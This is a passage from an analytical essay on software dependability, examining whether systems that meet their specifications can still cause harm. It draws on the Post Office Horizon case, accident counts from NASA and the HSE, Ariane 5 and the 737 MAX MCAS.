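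Describing the people and things around the machine can help with this. Ladkin and Sieker quote Jackson's example of a zoo turnstile that admits one visitor for two coins. A programmer might expect the sequence coin, coin, visitor to repeat. But a teacher with twenty children may put in forty coins as fast as possible while the children are still going through. Jackson recommends putting the visitors in the diagram of the problem, so that developers have to consider what visitors do. Developers of the barrier who had to describe everyone who uses the exit lane would probably have thought of pedestrians.

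This kind of inquiry needs limits, or it will never end. Jackson bases them on the customer's responsibilities and authority. The customer for the zoo turnstile is the manager of admissions, who is responsible for visitors but has no authority over the lions, so the developers should study the visitors and not the lions' cages. The limit works less well if the person who commissions a system isn't responsible for everyone it can hurt. A parking manager, for example, might think pedestrians are somebody else's concern.

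Engineers can also take each assumption in *E* and look for circumstances in which it would be false. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that automatically releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so the handbrake could come off while the driver is waiting in a parked car on a hot day. Van Lamsweerde concludes that engineers working on the handbrake have to consider the air conditioning, although the two seem unrelated.

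Jahanian notes that safety specifications in the process industry usually state what a system must do, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. They seldom include what Jahanian calls negative requirements, which state what must not happen. For example, no reset command should energise a trip relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown. People often leave these requirements out because they assume that the supplier already knows about such faults. Verification and validation mainly check whether the system complies with the specification, so they miss the omitted requirements too.

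Jahanian suggests failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out the consequences of each way a system can fail. For faults that the specification still does not cover, Jahanian recommends inspecting the program itself. One technique, Failure Mode Reasoning, analyses the program's code to find which faulty inputs or settings could produce a wrong output. Another runs large numbers of automatically generated tests on a simulated system. Jahanian reports that both techniques have found failures that the specification did not cover, but this is based on personal experience, not a controlled comparison. Both techniques often require specially built tools.

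For the barrier, Failure Mode Reasoning would show that a false "clear" is enough to bring the arm down on a vehicle. This could lead engineers to the broken wire and perhaps to the high trailer, but it would be less likely to lead them to the woman, because the input was not faulty when the arm hit her. Automated tests would produce the same sequence, three seconds of "clear" followed by a falling arm, but somebody would still have to realise that a person might be underneath. A negative requirement such as "the arm must not hit anyone" would be more useful. Once it is in *R*, engineers will find that they cannot derive it from *E* and *S*, and can see that the controller has no way of detecting people.

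### Why nobody can prove that a specification is complete

Ladkin and Sieker call a specification complete if it specifies suitable behaviour for everything that happens while the system is operating. They note that many people consider this nearly impossible because it requires perfect foresight. Engineers can instead check a specification exhaustively against a chosen list of criteria, which Ladkin and Sieker call relative completeness. In 2014 they recommended that the third edition of IEC 61508 require this check, along with checks for consistency and ambiguity, since the second edition required none of them.

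Relative completeness is worth having, but it depends on the list it is measured against. Ladkin and Sieker mention TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions. Researchers had used a semi-formal language to analyse its requirements for completeness and consistency, but the system still turned out to have properties that can contribute to a collision.

A longer list would not solve the problem entirely. A proof shows that one statement follows from others. It can show that *R* follows from *E* and *S*, but not that *E* is true of car parks or runways, or that *R* includes everything people need. Jackson (2020) wrote in *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list discussion, that the logical consistency of a formal model does not guarantee that the model matches the world. Engineers can add a statement to justify *E*, but then they need a reason to believe that statement too, so at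 some point they have to go and look at the trailers.

Observation also has limits, since an engineer who has seen a thousand trailers may still not have seen the highest one. Jackson's 1997 paper argues that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because there is no limit to what might be relevant to it. This claim is strongest for places open to the public. In a locked machine room with one trained operator, the exceptions may be few enough for engineers to find nearly all of them, although they could not prove that they had.

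Jackson's view seems to have hardened. In 1997 Jackson thought it reasonable to demand a formal specification of the machine, because engineers have made its interface precise. In the 2021 slides, Jackson calls such a specification "impossible", because the world does not support reliable abstraction. Taken literally, this is too strong, since "lower the arm after three seconds of 'clear'" is easy to formalise. The claim is more plausible if it means that no formal specification of the machine can guarantee the desired effects in the world.

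Proof works better when the subject is mathematical. Jackson's example is a program that computes a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every point in a given set. The points satisfy the axioms of geometry without exception, so a specification can cover every possible input. But the proof cannot show whether the customer needed the convex hull or the smallest cube around the points.

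## Who decides whether a failure has occurred?

Since no proof can settle whether a requirement covers everything people need, somebody has to judge whether the barrier failed the woman. Brian Randell, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, included this judge in the theory. *On Failures and Faults* (Randell, 2003) returns to the two concepts because real systems are often far less dependable than their owners and users need. In Randell's talk *Facing Up to Faults* (2004), a system fails if some other system "makes, or could in principle have made," a judgement that the first system's activity or inactivity constitutes failure. A system is dependable if the judge considers its failures rare or insignificant enough.

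On this account there are always three systems: the given system, its environment, and a judging system, which Randell calls "judgemental". In the 2008 talk, Randell applies the term to anything from a circuit that detects failures while a machine is running, to a person holding a copy of the specification, to a court of enquiry. Randell added, in a mailing-list discussion that Morgan (2020) quotes in *Program Specification*, that the environment and the judge can be the same system. For example, a driver who sees the arm descending on the car's roof can tell without anyone else's help that something has gone wrong.

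Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error and accept that failures can be disputed, but their 2004 definition of failure doesn't mention a judge. In the 2008 talk, a failure occurs when the service "is adjudged to have deviated" from fulfilling the function. This affects the rest of the chain because people normally work back from a failure to the error and the fault. If the installer denies that the barrier failed the woman, they have no reason to accept that it contained a fault.

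### What a judge needs

A judge needs a criterion for correct service and evidence of what happened. A specification can supply the criterion if it exists and is complete, accurate and agreed, but Randell remarks that the specification is often "part of the problem". The owner and the installer disagree about the woman's accident because they have different criteria. Two investigators could agree that the arm must never hit anyone and still reach different verdicts if one believes that the woman walked into an arm that was already down.

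Randell's wording leaves it unclear whether a verdict makes an event a failure or only reports that it was one. The phrase "could in principle have made" suggests that no actual verdict is needed, so a barrier arm that comes down too early on an empty lane at night can fail without a witness. But the phrase alone would make almost any event a failure, since we can imagine a judge who would object to almost anything. Anyone who claims that the barrier failed therefore has to name a judge, or at least a criterion, much as Garnsworthy wanted them to name a specification.

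Randell also says that different judges, or one judge at different times, may disagree, and that a judge may itself fail in the view of some higher judge. This is hard to understand if verdicts create failures, because a judge could then be overruled but never mistaken. People who think that a court got the facts wrong usually mean more than that a later court disagreed with it. It seems better to treat a verdict as a claim about the service. Once somebody has fixed the criterion, that claim is true or false. The higher judge can be wrong too, and in practice appeals end when no higher court remains or people lack the money or interest to continue.

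Randell and Maciej Koutny developed a formal notation, structured occurrence nets, that represents part of this. An occurrence net is a diagram of what happened, or allegedly happened, with events, the conditions between them, and arrows for causes. A structured net links several such diagrams. In one of Randell's examples, a judge has incomplete evidence of the events, states and causal connections, and relations called "retains" and "discards" link what happened to what the judge knows. Similarly, if nobody recorded when the car left the detector, a judge of the woman's accident can't tell whether the arm came down on time or early. Randell's example models the judge's evidence but not the criterion, so it could explain why two investigators disagree, but not why the owner and the installer do. Randell said in 2008 that much work remained to establish whether the nets were useful.

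### The Post Office and Horizon

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu, in all its branches. Sub-postmasters ran many of the branches under contract. Every four or five weeks, each sub-postmaster had to compare the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated.

Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £4,000 and pays out £3,000. It should have £11,000. If Horizon records one receipt of £1,000 twice, it will calculate

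10,000 + 5,000 − 3,000 = £12,000,

and the branch will appear to be £1,000 short. The figures would look the same if the receipts had really been £5,000 and somebody had stolen £1,000. A shortfall is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for such shortfalls, which it attributed to carelessness, mistakes or crime. In August 2015, after a BBC programme about Horizon, it told sub-postmasters that there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches concerned. Its solicitors wrote in July 2016 that human error or dishonesty in branches was the most likely cause.

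A group of sub-postmasters sued, and the High Court reached a different conclusion. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Post Office's own expert, Robert Worden, accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. Fraser called the version used until 2010 "not remotely robust" and said the robustness of its successor was questionable. If a branch had an unexplained shortfall between 2000 and 2017, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused it. The 2015 statement was factually incorrect to the extent that it conflicted with these findings. Fraser did not decide what had caused the shortfall in any particular claimant's branch.

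Most of this dispute was about evidence. Both sides would presumably have agreed that an accounting system should not lose correctly entered money, and it is hard to imagine a specification that permits it. A sub-postmaster, Mr Latif, testified that £2,000 had disappeared from Horizon during a transfer between two terminals. The Post Office replied, in effect, that this could not have happened if Latif had followed the correct steps. But a description of how a system should behave is poor evidence of how it did behave, particularly when the question is whether the two differ. Fraser believed Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train other sub-postmasters.

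A case from Lepton, in Yorkshire, shows how a judge can fail for lack of evidence. In October 2012 a customer there paid a telephone bill of £76.09. The Post Office's management records indicated that the postmaster had then reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged the branch that amount. The postmaster paid but denied reversing anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. Fujitsu's more detailed audit data, which unlike the management records included which keys people had pressed, showed that the postmaster was right. In the terms of Randell's nets, the management records had kept the reversal but discarded the evidence of who made it.

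Fujitsu did not judge failures consistently either. In February 2006 one of its engineers wrote that a problem "has been around for years" and affected several sites in most weeks. Yet Fraser found that Fujitsu had closed too many incidents with a code for user error, even where its own investigation had ruled that out.

### Broken code, missing functions and the boundary

The bugs behind the false shortfalls were faults in the code, and their effects count as failures under both the specification-based and function-based definitions. The National Lottery dispute was different. Some branches sold lottery products through terminals that belonged to a separate system run by the lottery operator, Camelot. No automatic process transferred these sales into Horizon until a change known as the Ping fix.

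The Post Office said the change was meant to avoid "non compliance issues", which suggests it thought the branches had been doing something wrong. Fraser concluded that the change had nothing to do with carelessness by sub-postmasters and remedied "a deficiency in the functionality of Horizon". If the specification never required an automatic transfer, Horizon did not fail by the specification-based definition. It may have failed by the function-based definition, since people wanted accurate branch accounts. But a system's owner can want accurate accounts and still intend staff to do some of the work by hand.

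Fraser cites the fall in the value of the Post Office's lottery corrections to branch accounts, from £22.8 million in 2007 to £11.3 million in 2010, £4.5 million in 2011 and under £1 million in 2012, the year of the fix. Most of the fall came before 2012, so the figures are weaker evidence for the fix than they look. The purpose stated in the Post Office's own document is better evidence that the two separate systems had caused problems.

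Another dispute was about what counted as part of Horizon. For the trial, the parties agreed that it consisted of hardware, software and communications equipment in the branches and data centres. This definition excluded transaction corrections, which the Post Office used to adjust a branch's accounts when it found a discrepancy. Worden nevertheless counted them as an essential safeguard, and distinguished "transient" effects on accounts from lasting ones. Fraser rejected the distinction and kept to the agreed definition.

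In dependability theory, if corrections are part of the system, a false shortfall that staff remove before it reaches the sub-postmaster is an error that never causes a failure. If corrections are outside the system, Horizon has already failed when it delivers the wrong figure, and the Post Office is repairing the consequences. A false shortfall that the sub-postmaster has seen is a failure either way, because the service was incorrect until the correction arrived.

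In July 2016, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described the organisation's IT as "not fit for purpose". That same month, the Post Office's solicitors were blaming people in branches. Fraser found the board's view consistent with the judgment. But the criticism covered the Post Office's IT in general and also concerned cost and difficulty of change, so it doesn't show that the board accepted that Horizon had created false shortfalls.

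### Judging the judges

The Post Office challenged the judge as well as the findings. During the trial it asked Fraser to step down so that another judge could start again. Fraser refused, and a judge of the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Before the final judgment came out, the Post Office also considered appealing against it. The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), a document from the Post Office's files, says it had lost "on virtually every point" except that the current version of Horizon was relatively robust.

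A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams then examined how the Post Office had treated people based on Horizon's figures. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, Williams found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, that around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences.

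The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) also lists among the inquiry's themes the evidence used in prosecutions and what senior executives knew, and when. Both concern the Post Office's role as a judge of Horizon. The remaining volumes had not appeared by July 2026, when Williams reported on the rest of the work in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), and the inquiry plans to publish them together. So far the inquiry has added much more about the harm caused by the wrong verdicts than about the bugs, which the 2019 judgment still covers more fully.

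### Judging in hindsight

If a judge can decide after the event what a system should have done, it may seem that any harm can be ruled a failure. A supplier could deliver exactly the system the customer ordered and learn years later that the system had been failing all along.

Part of the reply is that a late verdict can rest on new evidence without applying a new criterion. Fraser's verdict on the bugs came up to 19 years after the events, but nobody in 2000 would have accepted an accounting system that recorded debts that did not exist. The evidence was new, though much of it only to the sub-postmasters, since Fujitsu's engineers had been recording it for years. Fraser also limited his verdict to the versions in use at the time. He did not treat the improved version of 2017 as evidence that earlier versions had been robust, or their bugs as evidence that the system was still unreliable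 in December 2019.

A late criterion is harder to defend. One test is to ask whether the people who commissioned the system would have accepted the criterion beforehand, if somebody had put it to them. The woman's accident passes this test, but not every harm does. A driver who rams the lowered arm to avoid paying will have a damaged car, but hardly any judge would conclude that the arm should have been up. (A definition of safety based on harm would treat this case differently.)

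Owners may give convenient answers after an accident, so documents written before the dispute can help. Fraser gave considerable weight to internal records for this reason, although they were mostly evidence of what Horizon had done. For the lottery terminals, we would need to know what the Post Office had wanted Horizon to do in 2000. A later improvement doesn't settle that, or every upgrade would prove that the previous version had failed. The objection from hindsight therefore has some force where the original purpose is uncertain, but very little against the findings about broken code.

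### Counting failures

Engineers also can't calculate a failure rate until somebody decides what counts as a failure. Suppose bugs create 1,000 false shortfalls a year across 10,000 branches, and staff correct 900 of them before anyone has to pay. The rate is 0.1 failures per branch per year if every false shortfall counts, but 0.01 if only the uncorrected ones do.

Avižienis and colleagues concede in the 2004 paper that the field had not yet agreed on measures of dependability. Ladkin likewise thinks that the taxonomy gives "software failure" a clear meaning but doesn't determine how to measure software reliability. Randell's definition makes the difficulty more obvious, because a judge decides which events count towards the failure rate and also whether failures are "sufficiently rare".

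The remedy is to choose the criterion for failure before counting failures and state it with the result. Randell's account allows this, because a contract can name as judge a person who has the specification. The failure rate will then be meaningful, though it may leave out failures that matter to other people.

A fixed criterion is also not enough without adequate records. In the Horizon trial the parties had agreed what the system was, but the experts still couldn't count its failures, because Fujitsu had not kept full and accurate records of how many reported incidents turned out to be bugs. For most of Horizon's life there were also no figures for how many corrections resulted from bugs. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss in the branch accounts because of a bug. Fraser disagreed, and held that the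 court did not need a precise mathematical answer to find a material risk. That seems right for deciding whether Horizon was "extremely unlikely" to have caused a shortfall, but somebody buying the more reliable of two accounting systems would need a more precise answer.

### Building for a later verdict

Designers can't build a system to satisfy a judgment that nobody has made yet. Randell would agree at least in part, since the 2008 talk says that listing all of a system's possible failures beforehand is normally impracticable, and offers the judging system as an alternative. This alternative explains what failure means but doesn't provide a method of design, so designers still need a specification, which we can think of as their best prediction of what later judges will accept.

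They can also improve the prediction. In an engineers' discussion of Horizon, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell expected many developers to say after a failure, "If we'd only known". Tockey (2021), in *Post Office Horizon System*, replied that many of them could equally say "If we'd only asked". Tockey recommends replacing requirements in ordinary English with diagrams that have an exact meaning, then checking whether the developers have considered every event in every state. For the barrier, this check would find the arm stuck halfway, but it would find the problem with pedestrians only if "a person enters the lane" was on the list of events. Tockey accepts that software can meet its requirements and still be unfit for its purpose, but regards that as a different problem from incompleteness.

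A verdict of failure need not be a verdict of blame, though the complaint is strongest if it is. The owner can say that the barrier failed the woman and still believe that its designers did everything anyone could reasonably have expected. A separate judge may have to decide whether they did.

Designers can also help a later judge by having the system keep the right evidence. Horizon stored the keystrokes, but the Post Office had to request them from Fujitsu, which charged for requests above a certain number each year. Fraser thought the Post Office should have consulted this data in serious disputes, and certainly before prosecuting anyone. The barrier could similarly log the detector's signal, the controller's input and the position of the arm. The owner and the installer could tell from the log whether the wire had been broken at the time, but not whether the arm should come down on pedestrians.

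## How often do systems that met their specifications cause harm?

The barrier is an invented example. To find out how common such accidents are, researchers would have to collect real ones and check whether each system met its specification. Nobody seems to have done exactly this. Researchers have instead counted misunderstood requirements, inadequate specifications and missing code. These categories only partly overlap with harm from compliant systems, because a system with an inadequate specification may also have violated it, and the specification may have required the missing code.

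### Counts from testing, industry and spaceflight

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined the safety-related software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft projects, 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Most of these errors are faults in the terminology of dependability theory. For each one, Lutz looked for the defect in the program, then for the human mistake behind it, and then for the flaw in the development process that had made the mistake more likely.

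About half the errors were what Lutz calls behavioural faults, where the software did something, but not what the functional requirements called for. These made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors, or roughly 102 of the 209. The rest were omitted operations (often a check that an input was reasonable), wrong values for a condition or limit, and incorrect interaction with other components.

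Ladkin cites Lutz's work for the claim that over 95% of the failures studied were neither hardware failures nor failures of the software to meet its specifications. That would leave at most 10 departures from specification among the 209 errors, but Lutz's behavioural faults alone number about 102.

The two figures can be brought closer together, because "requirements" is ambiguous in the same way as "required" in IEC 61508. Lutz found that the main human mistake behind faults other than interface faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. If nobody had written the requirement down, the program may have met its specification and still not done what the spacecraft needed, but if it was written down and a programmer misread it, the program departed from its specification. Nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from not recognising requirements involved missing requirements,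 so both situations were probably common, and Lutz's figures don't support 95%.

Lutz's comparison between safety-related and other errors is more useful than the 52% or the 47%, because both groups come from the same projects and tests, so the peculiarities of the sample matter less. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to be associated with functional faults that affected safety as with those that did not. Lutz concludes that safety-related errors tend to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors originate more often in design.

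*AutoReq* (2017), a paper on verifying the requirements of control systems, cites an aerospace project in which 49% of the requirements errors came from incorrect facts about the world. These are mistakes in the domain knowledge, *E*. The figure doesn't measure how many of the requirements errors would have led to an accident.

Nor did the Voyager and Galileo errors harm anyone, since engineers caught them before the software went into use. Industrial incidents are closer to the question. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause from one phase of the system's life. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentages, and the number of incidents follows from them:

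| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE did not draw the 34 incidents at random. *Out of control* (2003), the HSE booklet that contains the analysis, presents the case studies mainly to raise awareness and show that people could have prevented obvious defects. If HSE had drawn the incidents at random, the 95% confidence interval for the first share would run from about 29% to 61%.

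Some incidents are also hard to assign to a single phase. If a factory changes its process but not its control system, the system may still meet a specification that is now wrong. HSE's reviewers could reasonably put such a case under specification or under changes after commissioning. HSE planned a new analysis of more incidents and hired a consortium led by the consultancy Adelard to start work on it, but the 2003 edition still contains the 1995 analysis.

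*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) is a larger and more recent count from NASA. It classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, of which 31 involved spacecraft. The reviewers judged that added code could have prevented 22 of the 55 incidents (40%). They attributed only 10 (18%) to poor programming or other traditional problems of computer science. (The abstract gives 16%, but the table of incidents has 10.) One incident is in both groups, so 24 are in neither. Many of these involved wrong data or a bad command from an operator.

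Most of the 55 incidents destroyed or endangered equipment. Only eight killed or injured people:

| Incident | People harmed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–87 | 4 killed | Poor programming |
| Patriot missile, 1991 | 28 killed | Poor programming |
| Multidata radiation machine, 2003 | 15 killed | Neither |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | 12 seriously injured | Missing code |
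| Red Wings Flight 9268, 2012 | 5 killed | Missing code |
| Airbus A400M test flight, 2015 | 4 killed | Neither |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 killed | Missing code |
| Alaris infusion pump, 2020 | 1 killed | Poor programming |

Missing code accounts for three of the eight incidents but 351 of the 403 deaths (87%). Without the 737 MAX, it accounts for 5 of 57 deaths (9%). The share of harm attributed to missing code therefore depends mainly on whether one counts incidents or deaths and on how one classifies the 737 MAX.

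*The Safety-Critical Systems Club Newsletter* (2020) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. That doesn't establish whether the specification left out pedestrians elsewhere on the road or the developers failed to implement it. Accident reports often lack this information. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found that in several reports on spacecraft accidents, investigators blamed the software without examining how people had developed it.

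### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited, destroying four scientific satellites. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system had two identical units, one active and one backup, both running software from Ariane 4.

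One part of this software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left it in. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than

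2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The backup unit stopped, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

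Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's load, because they believed these values could not get too large. They were right about Ariane 4, but the project partners then agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the inertial system, so nobody checked the belief against the new rocket.

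The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such exception, and the board accepted that the supplier was only following it. The unit then stopped supplying flight data, which the specification must also have required, but no unit could have met both requirements after the exception. The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the software, and used "failure" for the flight as a whole.

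By the specification-based definition, the rocket failed, since it was supposed to reach orbit and didn't, but the inertial units arguably did not fail. The backup could not help because both units ran the same software. NASA notes that spacecraft designers still usually rely on one primary software load, even if several computers carry copies of it.

Prokop classifies Ariane 5 as poor programming rather than missing code. That is hard to reconcile with the board's account or with the test for missing code, because a few lines to protect the conversion would have saved the rocket. Reclassifying it would raise the share of missing code only from 40% to 42%. But Ariane 5 was one of the best-documented accidents in the sample, so reviewers have probably disagreed with investigators about others too.

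### MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

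On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it back up, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, after another false reading.

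As Daniels and Tudor wrote, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly. Jackson made much the same point in a mailing-list discussion by asking whether the disasters were due to formal errors in the code. Boeing had wrongly assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within seconds and counteract it. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. That crew responded as Boeing had expected, but the next crew, which also had several other warnings to deal with, did not.

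Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors that covered both failure and design error, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, and the incorrect calibration of that sensor during an earlier repair. It found that using a single sensor had met all the certification requirements. SCSC summarises the report more bluntly as finding "design flaws" in MCAS, poor training, and a breakdown in certification oversight. Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause of the second crash. American investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but thought the crew's performance should have been included too.

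Another of the nine factors was a clear departure from requirements. An alert should have warned pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a mistake in the display software, it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The Lion Air accident therefore involved one piece of software that met its requirements and another that did not, and a count that gives each accident a single label would leave out one of them.

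Prokop classifies MCAS as missing code, presumably because comparing the two sensors could have stopped it. MCAS is also one of nine incidents in the sample classed as "unknown-unknowns", problems nobody could reasonably have known about in advance. That seems too generous, because according to a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

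### Adding the requirement afterwards

After almost any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have ruled it out. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop wonders whether the specification should have contained a line such as "Software calculations shall consider crossing the international date line". But Prokop thinks that requirements in practice are not nearly detailed enough to prevent many of these incidents, and that a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find this problem.

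Accidents that people would not normally blame on a specification can also be attributed to a missing requirement. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed an incoming missile because a small rounding error in its clock had grown over about 100 hours of continuous operation. Prokop classifies this as poor programming. But the designers had expected a battery to move often and to run for only a few hours at a time, so one could equally say that the specification lacked a requirement for the system to remain accurate for 100 hours.

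If "missing requirement" can describe every accident, the label doesn't distinguish one kind from another. Prokop's sample is particularly prone to this problem because it includes only incidents involving software that, in hindsight, somebody possibly could or should have written differently. Prokop remarks that in all 55 cases one could argue that the software performed exactly as programmed, but every program does what its code makes it do, whether or not it meets its specification.

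The difficulty is smaller if investigators separate two questions that "missing requirement" combines. The first is whether the specification in force before the accident allowed the behaviour (in the earlier notation, whether the behaviour lies in *A*). Investigators can often answer this from the old documents. A requirement written afterwards produces a smaller set, *A*′, but doesn't change what *A* allowed, so it has no bearing on whether the Patriot's original specification demanded accuracy after 100 hours.

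The other is whether people should have written a stricter specification. Hindsight distorts this judgment, because knowing about the accident makes the missing requirement look obvious. Prokop tries to allow for this with a class of unknown-unknowns. All nine incidents in that class are among the 22 with missing code, so leaving them out reduces the share from 40% (22 of 55) to 24% (13 of 55). The correction relies on the reviewers' opinion of what was reasonable, and MCAS shows how easily others might disagree with it.

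A new requirement is weak evidence that the old ones were wrong. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at changes that engineers made to the requirements for seven spacecraft after problems in flight. The earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. The engineers were mostly adding requirements to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had broken or had unexpected limits. If an antenna jams and engineers add a requirement that the software work without it, a later reader could easily mistake that requirement for one the engineers had overlooked before launch.

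### From shares to rates

The counts are still good evidence that inadequate specifications are not a rare cause of incidents. If they were the primary cause of no more than 10% of the 34 incidents HSE analysed, that would be at most three, and HSE's reviewers would have been wrong about at least 12 of the 15 they blamed on specification. The reviewers may be biased, but it is hard to believe they were that wrong.

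The similarity between the three counts is probably a coincidence and shouldn't be treated as confirmation, because they measure different things. About half of the Voyager and Galileo errors involved software that didn't follow its requirements, 44% of HSE's incidents involved inadequate specifications, and 40% of Prokop's involved code that might have helped.

Specification faults may also make up a larger share of faults in service than in development. In the KFK experiment on reactor shutdown programs, acceptance testing removed most of the other faults but few of the specification faults. Specification faults could therefore plausibly account for a large share of accidents, though one experiment can't determine how large.

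These figures give the proportion of incidents that had a certain kind of cause, but somebody deciding whether to trust a compliant system wants to know how often such systems cause harm. To calculate that rate, researchers would also need to count the compliant systems that harmed nobody. A committee of the US National Research Council complained in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that the lack of systematic reporting of significant software failures made the risks of such failures hard to evaluate.

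The difference can be large. Imagine 10,000 parking barriers, of which 9,000 meet their specifications and 1,000 do not. Over a year, 18 of the compliant barriers and 12 of the others injure someone. Compliant barriers then account for

18 / (18 + 12) = 60%

of the barriers that hurt people, which might suggest that meeting a specification is useless or worse. But the chance that a given barrier hurts someone is

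18 / 9,000 = 0.2% if it complies, and 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% if it does not.

The compliant barriers are six times safer and cause most of the injuries only because there are so many of them. As manufacturers get better at meeting specifications, the share of accidents involving compliant systems should rise, even if the total number of accidents falls.

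## Should safety be defined by harm and not by failure?

A barrier can meet its specification and still injure someone. This is puzzling only if we assume that a system is safe as long as it never fails, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks is a mistake. In *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), a column for Communications of the ACM, she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. A gun fired in an empty desert and later in a crowded shopping mall works equally well both times, so its reliability has not changed, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous.

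In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders (the people with an interest in it) find unacceptable. She defines failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its specified function for a specified time under specified conditions. She uses "specified" deliberately. To those who prefer "intended", she replies "intended by whom?" and adds that engineers could not have designed for an intention supplied only after an accident.

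Leveson therefore keeps the specification-based definition of failure. On this view, the barrier that hit the woman was unsafe without having failed.

### Accidents without failures

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives several examples of accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified. In one, US Navy aircraft were transporting missiles. As a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody had known it could do this.

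A less dangerous example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars.

Leveson believes that most software-related accidents are of this kind. The column reports that, among hundreds of such accidents seen over 40 years, none involved a faulty implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". This claim is weaker than it appears, because almost any software accident can be attributed to a missing requirement. C. W. Johnson of the University of Glasgow and C. M. Holloway of NASA also warn that poor requirements are often difficult to distinguish from problems elsewhere in development. But Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability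 does not depend on how common these accidents are, and the missile example shows that they happen.

### From a loss to an unsafe command

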